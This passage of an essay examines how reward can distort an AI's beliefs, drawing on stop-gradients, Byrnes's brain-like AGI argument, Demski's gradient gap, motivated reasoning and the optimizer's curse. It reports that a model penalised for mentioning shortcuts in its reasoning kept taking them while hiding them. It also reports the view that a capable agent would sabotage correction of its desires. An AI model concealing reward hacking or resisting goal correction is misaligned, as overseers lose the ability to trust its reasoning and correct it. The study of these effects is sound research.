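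If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very likely caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

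The model kept taking shortcuts, so training had not erased its knowledge of how to take them. Similarly, if the charger robot stops mentioning the door but still drives through it, its behavior shows that only its report has changed, not its belief. The figures can't rule out a subtler change, in which the model still finds these solutions but no longer represents them as shortcuts. The run was also small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released.

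*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake, and that later models could inherit the problem if they learn from earlier models' reasoning.

### Where to cut a language model

None of these language-model experiments blocked the gradient between knowledge and policy, so they can't show how much a block would help. In a robot model, the natural place for a block is where the expert reads from the backbone. In a language model, the layers that retrieve a fact and the layers that determine whether the model mentions it are part of one stack, and the same layer may contribute to both.

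Developers could freeze the language model and let reward update only a small network on top, as in Dreamer 4. The frozen backbone scored 0% in robots, but that is weak evidence against freezing a language model, which can already write good answers before any reinforcement learning. However, a small network may not be able to learn every skill that developers use reward to train, such as working through a long proof.

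Another option is to keep training on ordinary text alongside the reward, as the robot models do with images and text. Like the accuracy term in the door example, this limits the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the reward gradient still reaches the shared weights. It also keeps the model close to what people write, which isn't always true.

Reward can distort a model's beliefs even when the original weights are frozen. Howe and Carroll used *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes those weights and trains small additional matrices inside the model's layers. Removing the matrices would restore the original model exactly, but while they are in place, they change what each layer computes, including whatever serves as the model's beliefs.

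If the method adds matrices only to the last few layers, the reward can't change how the earlier layers process a given text. Researchers could train one copy of a model this way and another with matrices in every layer, then ask both copies factual questions whose answers were never rewarded in training. If only the second copy became too optimistic, the error would have come from changes to the earlier layers, which a stop-gradient could have prevented.

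## Wishful thinking in brain-like AGI: the argument for protected beliefs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain separates learning what is true from learning what to do, and that an AI built on similar principles would have to do the same. A language model, by contrast, has no obvious boundary between what it knows and what it says. Byrnes's argument starts with a thought experiment about a brain in which one bad experience can change everything, including eyesight.

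### What brain-like AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do any intellectual work people can do. Byrnes uses *brain-like AGI* to mean an AGI that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the brain as running a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented.

This design has a world model, a value function and a reward function. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out knowing nothing and builds the world model by predicting sensory input. Byrnes expects many evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that it starts out knowing nothing. The value function is learned from a lifetime of rewards. The reward function is built in and makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two older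 structures deep in the brain. Without it, he argues, the cortex could model the world but would have no reason to want anything, just as MuZero would act at random forever if every reward were zero.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a simple learning rule by which rewards shape an agent's desires. If the agent values a plan at 10 points but gets a reward of −5, the rule lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent's world model learns from observations instead.

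Byrnes mentions MuZero as an example of research in this direction, so an agent can have all these parts without keeping them separate.

### A spider in the outback

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) asks the reader to imagine redesigning a human brain so that backpropagation can reach every part of it. Whenever something very bad happens, the new learning rule adjusts the whole brain to make that event less likely in similar situations. Ned receives the upgrade and goes camping in the Australian outback. He wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running toward him.

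The rule makes Ned less keen on camping in the outback, as intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

The rule doesn't distinguish between these changes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ned has a 0.5 chance of going camping, a 0.8 chance of opening his eyes at the sound, and a 0.9 chance of recognising the spider. If he feels one unit of distress only when all three happen, his expected distress is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The gradient is 0.72 for camping, 0.45 for opening his eyes and 0.40 for recognition. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the following result.

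| | Before | After | After, if Ned lives in the outback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in the outback | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1 (fixed) |
| Chance of opening his eyes | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Chance of recognising the spider | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Ned's expected distress falls to 0.28, but only the change in his camping plans makes him safer. If he can't leave the outback, all he learns is to see less. The rule damages perception most when the agent can do little to change its situation.

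A stop-gradient on recognition would keep that number at 0.9, but reward could still train Ned to close his eyes, because reward is supposed to train actions. In the same way, reward can also shape what an agent attends to, what data it collects and which ideas it considers.

Ned's rule is a return-maximising loss. A return-predicting loss would instead train him to see spiders, because his brain would need to recognise them to predict distress. So the thought experiment supports keeping return-maximising losses out of perception, but not return-predicting ones.

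It also depends on where the distress comes from. If a separate detector caused it, failing to recognise the spider wouldn't make Ned feel any better. Byrnes thinks real brains have such detectors. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* describes a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects birds and is wired directly to another that makes the mouse run away. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem and hypothalamus learn almost nothing, because they calculate the reward. If they were trained to maximise a signal they produce themselves, they could just produce more of it.

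These detectors don't remove the danger, because rewards in the brain can also depend on thoughts. Byrnes suggests that when the body is short of salt, just thinking about eating a salty cracker brings a reward. This makes sense for choosing plans, but if the same reward trained the world model, it could make the cracker seem nearer than it is.

### Lions and unopened letters

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a related case in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Someone who visits Lion Country and gets mauled should learn not to plan such trips. But seeing a lion also ruins the day, and a visual cortex that learned from this would stop recognising lions. Alexander concludes that some brain regions are basically behavioural and improve with reinforcement learning, while others are basically epistemic (concerned with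 what is true) and would get worse.

Alexander uses this division to explain why people believe comfortable falsehoods. Many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes avoid checking. If their beliefs about tax were fully open to reward, they could convince themselves they had paid, and no letter from the tax office would change their minds. If those beliefs were only 5% open, reward might only teach them not to check. Alexander speculates that evolution never prepared the brain for taxes or politics, so thinking about them is spread across regions of both kinds.

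The 5% is only an illustration, and the letter example can be explained without reward changing any belief. Someone can leave the letter unopened and still believe, correctly, that it contains bad news. Showing that reward had changed the belief would require asking people who avoid such letters how much they expect to owe, then comparing their answers with the bills.

### Why prediction can do without reward

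The argument for protected beliefs has these steps:

1. A prediction supplies its own error signal, because the next observation shows what the agent should have predicted.
2. An action doesn't, because the agent sees only the result of what it did and not the results of the alternatives. It therefore needs a reward, and some way of judging whether that reward was good.
3. If a return-maximising loss can reach perception, changing what the agent perceives may raise predicted reward as effectively as changing what it does.
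4. Such a loss therefore tends to favour comforting percepts, even when they are false.
5. False percepts lead to bad actions.
6. So perception should learn from prediction errors, and return-maximising losses should train only the choice of actions.

The distinction between predicting and acting comes from *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, which Byrnes cites. Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into a better strategy. Suppose the charger robot gives a door a 20% chance of opening and the door opens. The robot should have given a higher probability, so it knows which way to adjust its prediction. But if it goes to the second dock and receives a reward of 0.3, it can't tell from that number alone whether to go there again. Demski says that prediction gets its gradients "for free" and action doesn't, and calls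 this difference the *gradient gap*.

Agents usually work out which actions are good by first learning to predict. An actor-critic agent learns to forecast its future reward, then counts an action as good if the forecast rises afterward. Similarly, when a company's profits fall, managers with a model of the business can trace the fall to weak sales or high production costs and decide what to change.

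The policy gradient is a partial exception, since it can train actions without forecasting anything. It credits every earlier action in proportion to the reward that followed, whether or not the action caused it. Undeserved credit should cancel out over many repetitions, but the signal is noisy, and Demski suspects that it works only if the agent keeps returning to the same situations.

Demski concludes that an agent seems to need two levels. An "incorruptible" level learns to predict, and its predictions provide the training signal for a second level that learns to act. The risk of corruption is an old problem in AI. In the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, small rules passed credit back to the rules that had activated them. Some rules became parasites, collecting credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. A belief that earned credit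 for leading to reward, whether or not it was true, might spread in the same way.

The gradient gap shows that a predictive model can learn without reward, but whether reward would do harm depends on the claim about comforting percepts. Demski's division also doesn't rule out all reward leakage. The critic belongs to the predictive level because it is meant to forecast reward correctly, so a return-predicting loss can shape the latent state, as in Dreamer, without breaching Demski's barrier.

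### An agent with two aims

Demski is unhappy with this conclusion and describes the reasoning behind it as conjecture. One practical complaint is that an agent's goals should influence what it models and how much computation it spends on each prediction, and a strict barrier prevents this. A return-predicting loss partly addresses the complaint, since it can make an agent remember the ball instead of the clouds, but it doesn't help the agent decide how long to think about the ball.

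The other complaint concerns agents that can redesign themselves. An agent with two levels chooses actions to get what it wants from the world, but forms beliefs with the aim of making them accurate. Demski says this looks like two agents with different aims. If the part that chooses actions could rewrite the whole system, it might remove the protection around the agent's beliefs and so destroy the structure that allowed it to act well.

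Byrnes replies that an agent can approve of a part of itself that doesn't share its goals. For example, a person who cares about world peace can enjoy owning AlphaZero, which only plays board games, without wanting to make it care about peace. He adds that even if he had full access to his own brain, he wouldn't retrain his low-level vision to maximise the reward that guides his decisions, because he wants to see the world as it is.

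Accurate beliefs help with nearly any goal, so this reply should hold for most agents whose goals concern the outside world. It is weaker for an agent that wants reward for its own sake, or that wants to feel safe more than to be safe, because such an agent might willingly edit its own perception. Byrnes thinks that most people have a weak desire of this kind, alongside many other desires, and that a brain-like AGI could acquire one too.

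The reply also doesn't apply to the rest of the design. Byrnes expects that a capable agent will, by default, sabotage the process that rewrites its *desires*, because it has reason to prevent changes that would make it stop wanting what it wants now. Developers may therefore find it easier to get an AGI to accept protected beliefs than correction of its goals. Even protected parts can conflict. Byrnes describes turning back from a narrow footbridge over a ravine because his brainstem reacted as though it was unsafe, even though he knew it was safe.

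### Is reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton seem to take the opposite view in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception and knowledge, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Byrnes chose his essay's title in response.

Byrnes's disagreement with the hypothesis that reward is enough depends on whether it refers to evolution or to learning within one lifetime. Evolution can be treated as a very slow learner that maximises the number of descendants, and Byrnes thinks the hypothesis is trivially true in that case, since evolution did produce brains that perceive. He thinks it is mostly false for learning within a lifetime, because brains also learn by prediction and from several other signals.

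Sutton's own explanation removes much of the conflict. In AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*, he said that reward is enough to specify the problem, but "not for the solution", and that an agent needs a model of the world to earn reward. A designer could accept this and still train the world model only on prediction errors. Byrnes rejects the narrower idea that the reward signal should directly train every part of the system.

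Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to the assumption that a single number can represent everything an agent needs. They point out that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and that the body monitors salt through taste, digestive signals and the concentration of the blood. These examples support Byrnes's view that brains use many signals, but not the view that beliefs need protection, because even if an agent had many rewards, all of them could still distort what it sees. Vamplew and colleagues agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward could give rise to knowledge and learning.

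### When accuracy pays

The best objection to the spider example is that a brain trained on reward would learn to see spiders, because missing them is worse. Several readers made this point about Alexander's lion in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Seeing the lion is unpleasant, but being eaten by it is far worse, so a learner that maximises total reward should accept the smaller loss.

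Whether this works depends partly on how soon the consequences arrive. Suppose learning bad news lowers reward by 1 point immediately, and ignoring it lowers reward by 100 points later. If the news is that a lion will attack within seconds, the agent does better by recognizing it. If the news is a tax bill with consequences two years away, an agent that discounts by 1% a day values the loss at 100 × 0.99⁷³⁰, or about 0.07 points, so it does better by not knowing. For this agent, the break-even delay is about 15 months. An agent that discounts by 0.1% a day values the same loss at about 48 points, so it does better by knowing about the bill.

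The agent also has to learn from the consequences. A person killed by a lion learns nothing from the mistake, so the largest part of the penalty never becomes a training signal within one lifetime. Natural selection can still act on such deaths, and may have protected vision from reward this way. The next table applies both conditions to examples from Alexander and his readers.

| Belief | Feedback after an error | Would reward keep the belief accurate? |
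|---|---|---|
| Whether walking normally hurts an injured foot | Immediate, at every step | Yes |
| Whether the shape is a lion | Fast, but possibly fatal | Over generations, less reliably within a lifetime |
| Whether tax is overdue | After months or years | Only for a patient learner |
| Whether a political programme worked | Slow and spread over many people | Hardly |
| Whether an investment that one never sells rose today | None | No |

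Alexander replies to the objection with an example about an investment. He imagines checking the price of Bitcoin every day and never selling. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel rich and a red one pointing down makes him feel poor, but what he sees has no later consequences. If reward trained his vision, he should eventually see green arrows every day. People don't, which suggests that something protects their vision from reward. Alexander admits that there is another explanation, which is that the brain may use the same circuits to see all colours and directions. A change large enough to turn this arrow green would then ruin his vision elsewhere, where errors do have consequences.

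Even fast feedback doesn't make reward favour *accurate* percepts. Suppose an agent loses 1 point whenever it sees a lion and runs away, whether or not the lion is real, and 100 points whenever it fails to see a real one. If its perception has to be a yes or a no, it gets the most reward by seeing a lion whenever the chance of one is above 1%. When the chance is 2%, 49 out of 50 of the lions it sees would be imaginary. Reward still causes an error here, though now a pessimistic one. An agent with protected beliefs could run away just as often while knowing that there was probably no lion, and could use that knowledge for other decisions, such as whether to move house.

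Fox, one of the readers, argues that an ideal reward maximiser would do this, since in theory it acts best when it conditions on correct probabilities. That is true of an ideal agent, but needing correct probabilities doesn't make reward a good way to learn them. An agent can learn them directly from prediction errors.

### What brains do

Byrnes's account of the brain has three levels of protection. Low-level sensory areas learn purely by prediction, without direct involvement of reward. Some higher visual areas learn from a separate reward signal. He suggests that the inferotemporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, gets a burst of dopamine for noticing anything important, whether frightening or exciting, so it is rewarded even for spotting a lion. Only the areas that make high-level decisions learn from the main reward signal, which tracks how well life is going.

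The details of these separate signals are uncertain. Byrnes explains them most fully in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, but in 2023 he added a notice that the essay contains important errors, mostly in how it maps the ideas onto anatomy.

Independent evidence suggests that vision could develop by prediction alone. In *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (2021), Zhuang and colleagues trained artificial networks on images without labels or rewards. The best of them predicted the activity of neurons in the visual areas that recognise objects about as well as networks trained on human labels did. So reward isn't necessary to produce such responses, though the brain may still use it.

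Information about reward does reach the visual cortex. Schultz (2016) reviews evidence that neurons there, including in V1 (the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes), respond first to what an image shows and then to how rewarding it is. In the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the second response follows the first by 60 to 300 milliseconds. A neuron can carry information about reward without having been trained by reward, just as a signal can pass forward through a network while a stop-gradient blocks gradients from flowing back. The order of the responses also suggests that the brain registers the object before its value.

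Other experiments show that reward changes what V1 learns. In *Reward Timing in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Shuler and Bear (2006) gave rats water at a fixed delay after a flash of light. With training, many V1 neurons came to signal when the water was due. This counts against the claim that low-level vision learns nothing from reward. But a prediction of when a reward will arrive can be right or wrong, so this looks like the effect of a return-predicting loss rather than wishful thinking.

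Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019) report evidence of wishful perception in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*. They showed people ambiguous blends of a face and a scene and paid them for correctly judging which was stronger, while a separate bet gave them a reason to hope for one answer. People's judgments were biased toward the answer they hoped for. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed part of this bias to a readiness to give that answer and part to how people gathered evidence from the image. Activity in people's visual cortex also shifted toward the desired category.

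So human perception isn't fully protected from desire, at least when an image is ambiguous. But the result doesn't show that reward trains the visual system to see what people want to see. Participants may have paid more attention to the features they hoped to find, which would change what they saw in that moment without changing how their visual cortex learns.

One of Alexander's readers, Gabriel, who has trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggests a more direct test of the learning. Experimenters would flash several random emoji on a screen and follow a particular one with a shock, a sweet drink or something unimportant. Gabriel expects people to become good at spotting an emoji that predicts the shock or the drink, and worse at spotting one that predicts nothing important. If a return-maximising signal trained vision, people should instead get worse at spotting the one that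 predicts a shock. The test would work best if people couldn't use the emoji to avoid the shock, because otherwise spotting it would increase their return.

In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav argued that the brain most likely has only one objective rather than several. If he is right, evolution found a way to keep people seeing lions without giving perception its own objective.

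### Designs with the separation built in

Two well-known proposals for advanced AI separate learning facts from pursuing reward. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun describes an agent whose world model learns by self-supervised prediction. A module that training can't alter measures the agent's discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. The agent searches for actions that the world model predicts will keep discomfort low. This is close to Byrnes's picture of the brain. LeCun also includes a "configurator" that adjusts perception and the world model to suit the current task. This would address Demski's practical complaint, but it also lets the agent's goals influence what it perceives.

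Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It is trained to explain observations rather than to please people, so there is no return-maximising loss that could distort its beliefs. Leaving out the part that acts avoids the problem of an agent with two aims. Anyone who builds an agent around such a system and trains the two together will again have to decide which parts reward can change.

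## How desires still affect beliefs when gradients are blocked

A stop-gradient can keep reward from directly changing a world model's parameters, but the agent's desires still guide where it looks, what it thinks about and which plan it follows. Those decisions can leave it with false beliefs or inflated hopes even if its world model learns only from prediction errors.

### Choosing what to look at

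Anyone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, and their brain's world model corrects itself whether or not they like the result. This is why people don't behave like the person Byrnes imagines in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), who spends all day opening a wallet, hoping each time to find it full of cash.

This protection weakens when people control what evidence they see. In Byrnes's example, someone wants to sincerely believe that socialists tend to be violent. Nobody can simply decide to believe this without evidence, but a person can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking about how those stories came up. Learning by prediction then forms the belief from the stories, all of which may be true, without any reward gradient reaching it.

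The trick works only if the world model ignores the search. A world model that kept track of it would learn only that searching for violent socialists turns up violent socialists, which is correct but is little evidence of how common they are. Suppose 5% of all news stories about a group report violence. Someone who reads 50 typical stories and 50 found by searching for violent ones will find violence in just over half of them. A model that ignores where the stories came from will then expect violence about ten times too often.

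An agent can also bias its data by choosing when to stop. Suppose the charger robot hopes that a door opens at least half the time, and stops testing it as soon as at least half of its attempts have succeeded. If the door really opens on 20% of attempts, the robot has a 20% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and stopping. If the first attempt fails, its successes still have a 25% chance of eventually catching up with its failures. In total, 40% of robots with this habit would stop with a recorded success rate of 50% or more, even though they recorded every result correctly. In the closed-loop identification problem, by contrast, the robot gives up on a good door after bad luck.

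The remedy is to decide on the sample before seeing the results. A robot that commits to 50 attempts can't stop on a lucky streak. Dreamer 4 similarly trains its dynamics model on a uniform sample of recordings instead of the successful ones. But a uniform sample of an agent's own experience still covers only the places it chose to go, so the designer also needs data that the agent didn't choose, such as random trials or other agents' recordings. Learning from such data is slower, because an agent that chooses the most informative observations needs fewer of them.

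### Why finding flaws is harder than making plans

The agent also selects its thoughts, which are another kind of data. Byrnes uses *valence* for the brain's running judgement of how good or bad the current thought is. The brain tends to keep and build on thoughts with positive valence and to drop those with negative valence. He treats a thought's valence as roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

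Suppose someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. They hold the ending in mind ("and then the coconut is open") and search for a beginning that would plausibly lead there. The attractive ending adds positive valence to every step of the search, so they keep searching. Now suppose the same person has designed a widget and is trying to work out how it might fail. The ending is now "and then the widget fails". Failure would mean embarrassment and more work, so every step of the search is unpleasant, and the person will give up at the slightest excuse.

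The table puts invented numbers on this account, including the two changes that Byrnes recommends.

| Search | Effort | Imagined ending | Pride in checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to open the coconut | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| How the widget could fail | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| The same, with less fear of being wrong | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| The same, with pride in checking plans | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

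The designer in the second row may judge a flaw correctly when a colleague points it out. The bias is that too few flaws come to the designer's mind. After an hour, the designer might have thought of five ways the widget could work and no ways it could fail, and so be too confident.

Byrnes explains confirmation bias in the same way. People learn that engaging seriously with a good argument can make them doubt what they believe. If the doubt would be unpleasant, the argument becomes unappealing before they have read it. Planning ability makes this worse, because better planners foresee the doubt sooner. The bias favors whatever the person wants at that moment, which may not be to succeed. For example, a child who resents having to pick up a bowl may act convincingly as if they can't.

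Some good habits develop without deliberate effort. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Where errors don't quickly affect the person who makes them, Byrnes recommends lowering the stakes of being wrong and taking pride in checking, as in the last two rows. Organisations can also use a *red team*, a separate group whose job is to make a plan fail. Its members want to find flaws, so they keep looking for them.

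Developers of AI systems now divide the work similarly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a mathematical solution and another judges whether each error is real. The design relies on language models often being able to correct a mistake they failed to find, once they are told where it is. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that models often struggle to check research-level proofs. In its method, an agent has to write out each step in full, and if it can't, that is taken as a sign of a gap. In Byrnes's terms, this replaces a search for failure with an attempt to succeed. Neither design depends on his theory, though, and agents built from the same model may miss the same errors.

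Byrnes acknowledges that anxious people are an exception. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, without wanting any of them to be true. Byrnes attributes this to *involuntary attention*, which works like an itch. The brain drops each unpleasant thought, but the feeling of anxiety keeps drawing attention, so the next thought is also about danger. In April 2026 he refined the account, comparing anxiety to the reflex that makes people turn toward a loud noise. He doesn't recommend rumination as a strategy for people, but an AI designer could copy the mechanism with an alarm that forces the agent to consider certain dangers. This would help only with dangers the alarm can recognise.

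### Concepts that contain a judgement

Desires can also enter the world model as something to predict. Byrnes counts valence among the brain's senses, alongside hunger and pain, and thinks the world model learns to predict it just as it predicts sights and sounds. Predicting valence acts like a return-predicting loss, so it doesn't favour optimism, but it affects which things the brain groups together. For example, words such as "pest" and "roadblock" imply disapproval. Less obviously, someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology may feel that Scientology isn't really a religion.

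Suppose the charger robot describes each object with two numbers, one for how much it looks like a dock and one for how much reward it gives. A working dock is (1, 1), a wall is (0, 0) and a broken dock is (1, 0). The broken dock is one unit from each of the others, so the robot will group it with the walls if reward counts for slightly more than appearance. This grouping helps when the robot needs to charge, but if someone asks how many docks the building has, the robot will leave out the broken one.

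Byrnes suspects that evolution favoured this arrangement because brains build world models to make decisions, and those decisions depend on valence. The drawback is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences specific judgements. Someone who likes Amazon is probably less inclined to believe it is breaking antitrust law than someone who dislikes it. This isn't always a mistake, because good qualities often go together. For example, a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres.

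Some apparent halo effects may not involve beliefs. Byrnes discusses a survey from 2000 in which people tended to rate technologies as either safe and beneficial or risky and useless. He suggests that some respondents took "how beneficial is it?" to mean "is it good overall?", in which case the bias was in their answers, as with the robot that flatters the person asking about the door. To prevent real halo effects in a machine, a designer could remove reward from both the encoder's inputs and its prediction targets, but the latent state might then include the clouds and omit the ball.

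### The best-looking of ten plans

An agent can expect too much from the plan it chooses even if its data, thoughts and concepts are all sound. Suppose the charger robot compares ten plans, each worth exactly 0.5. Its world model scores each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, so no plan's score is biased. But the robot picks the plan with the highest score, and the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations. On average, the robot therefore expects about 0.65 and gets 0.5.

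| Equally good plans compared | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Reward the robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.82 |

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. A stop-gradient can't prevent it, because the desire for a good outcome affects only the choice of plan and leaves the world model unchanged.

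The curse can also lead to bad decisions. Murphy gives the example of an agent that can stop and receive 0, or move on to a state with many possible actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Moving on is a mistake, but if the agent has tried ten of those actions once each, the best will seem worth about 1.44.

Real plans differ in value, which makes the error smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average amount by which the best-looking candidate's score is too high:

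(1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is 1.54 for ten candidates, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If that share is half, the winner's score is too high by 0.77 standard deviations. The formula also applies to language-model systems that test changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. Even a single candidate's score can be too high if the system keeps only changes that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the test overstates its effect by an average of 1.53 points.

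Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each score toward the average value of such plans, and moves unreliable scores further. Suppose the robot's plans are worth 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It scores a familiar route at 0.6 with almost no error, and an unfamiliar one at 0.7 with an error of 0.2. The adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.54, so the robot takes the familiar route. The adjustment works only if the robot knows roughly how large its errors are.

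### When search finds the model's mistakes

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation as a policy training inside a learned dynamics model, finding transitions that the model predicts wrongly, and using them to earn returns that don't carry over to the real environment. With ten random plans, the robot finds a favorable error only by chance, but a planner that improves its plans step by step can move toward such errors.

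*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Suppose a robot thinks a door opens 25% of the time, and the true figure is 20%. It correctly ranks the door below a dock with a reward of 0.3, but wrongly ranks it above a dock with a reward of 0.22. As the number of policies grows, a smaller error is enough to reverse some pair of them. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. A reversal can be trivial, though. Choosing the door over the dock with a reward of 0.22 loses the robot 0.02 in expected reward. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

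The amount of exploitation varies in practice. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that scored their plans with a reward model learned from preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except one, in which a robot opens a window. With a perfect scorer, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task. The reward model trained on 300 human labels failed fastest.

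The failures took two forms. On a task with a drawer, the scorer's rating of the robot's behavior rose while the true return fell, so the planner had found situations that the scorer overrated. On a task with a plate, both the rating and the true return fell. The plans looked good when the planner chose them but worse when it planned again a moment later, which is what the optimizer's curse would produce.

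Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict how well a scorer would rank the planner's proposals. One scorer for the drawer task was right on 88% of held-out examples, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. Developers therefore need to test a scorer on the plans the planner will consider.

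Optimistic forecasts don't always come from search, however. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns several planners predicted for their own plans with the returns they received. All the planners overestimated their returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon and 2.41 to 2.56 at the longest. If search were the main cause, their errors should have differed more. The paper attributes the optimism to the value function, whose training deliberately biased it upward.

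### Penalties for uncertainty

A common defence is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different starting points. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so a planner can treat disagreement as a warning. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, use an ensemble of value functions this way. Their planner takes five action sequences from a learned policy, improves each by following the gradient of predicted return through the world model, and carries out the first action of the best one. Then it plans again. The gradient changes only the actions. For each imagined step, the planner subtracts

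0.01 × (average of the value estimates) × (their standard deviation)

Suppose one plan leads to a state that the networks value at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and another leads to a state that they value at 55, with a standard deviation of 15. After the penalty for disagreement, the values are 49 and 46.75, so the planner picks the first plan, because the networks agree more about where it leads. The formula assumes that values are positive. If the average were negative, disagreement would raise the value instead of lowering it.

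Across 24 simulated control tasks, Dream-MPC raised the average score of BMPC, a strong existing agent, by 20.5%. Its penalty on ensemble disagreement contributed little. Removing the penalty from the trained agents lowered the score slightly on three of four tasks and raised it on the fourth, but all the differences were close to the noise. The penalty mattered more when the planner also collected the training data. Adding it to TD-MPC2's own planner lowered performance in all three groups of tasks, even though that agent is known to overestimate values. Disagreement isn't the same as error. If every network overrates a state, their disagreement won't reveal the error, and if the networks disagree about a good plan, the planner may avoid it unnecessarily.

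Planning only a few steps ahead and replanning often may protect an agent better. *Dream-MPC* checked for model exploitation on one task and found only small differences between predicted and actual returns, which it says is probably due to the short horizon and constant replanning. A robot that replans can abandon a bad route after one step, but it can't undo the harm if that step sends it down the stairs.

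### Can an AI avoid motivated reasoning?

Byrnes thinks that no practical design for an AGI could stop desires from affecting beliefs altogether. The argument in *Valence & Beliefs* is a dilemma:

1. An AI either can or can't apply its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking, for example by picking out the most informative things to learn from.
2. If it can, its desires can influence what it reads and thinks about, so it will be open to motivated reasoning.
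3. If it can't, it will never realistically do innovative science at a human level.

Byrnes puts GPT-4 among the systems that can't. He isn't very worried about those that can, because he expects a sufficiently smart AI to see that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct most of the distortion.

Charlie Steiner, who commented on drafts of the essay, doubts that the bias is so fundamental. Steiner argues that it arises only if the part that judges thoughts can't adapt to context. People have limited control over how their thoughts feel to them, but an AI's judge could take the purpose of a thought as an input. When the AI is looking for flaws, the thought "the widget fails" could then count as +3 instead of −3, and the search would be as easy as looking for a way into the coconut.

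Byrnes replies, with low confidence, that this probably wouldn't work as a rule in the source code. Thinking often mixes planning with checking, and an AI has to weigh time spent on each, so both need a common measure of value. If the idea did work, he says, the resulting AI would be almost the same as one that had learned good habits of thought.

The problem with time is hard to avoid because something has to decide when the AI starts checking. If that decision serves the AI's other goals, the AI may put off checking for the same reason people do. A designer could fix in advance the share of time spent checking, as with the 50 attempts at the door, but the AI would then check trivial plans too much and dangerous ones too little.

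The researcher Carl Shulman proposes rewarding accuracy, by training AIs to do well in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, or to use habits of reasoning that lead to good predictions. If an event has probability p and the AI forecasts f, a standard scoring rule gives an average reward of −(f − p)² plus a constant. This is highest when f = p, so training the AI to maximise its reward also trains it to forecast accurately.

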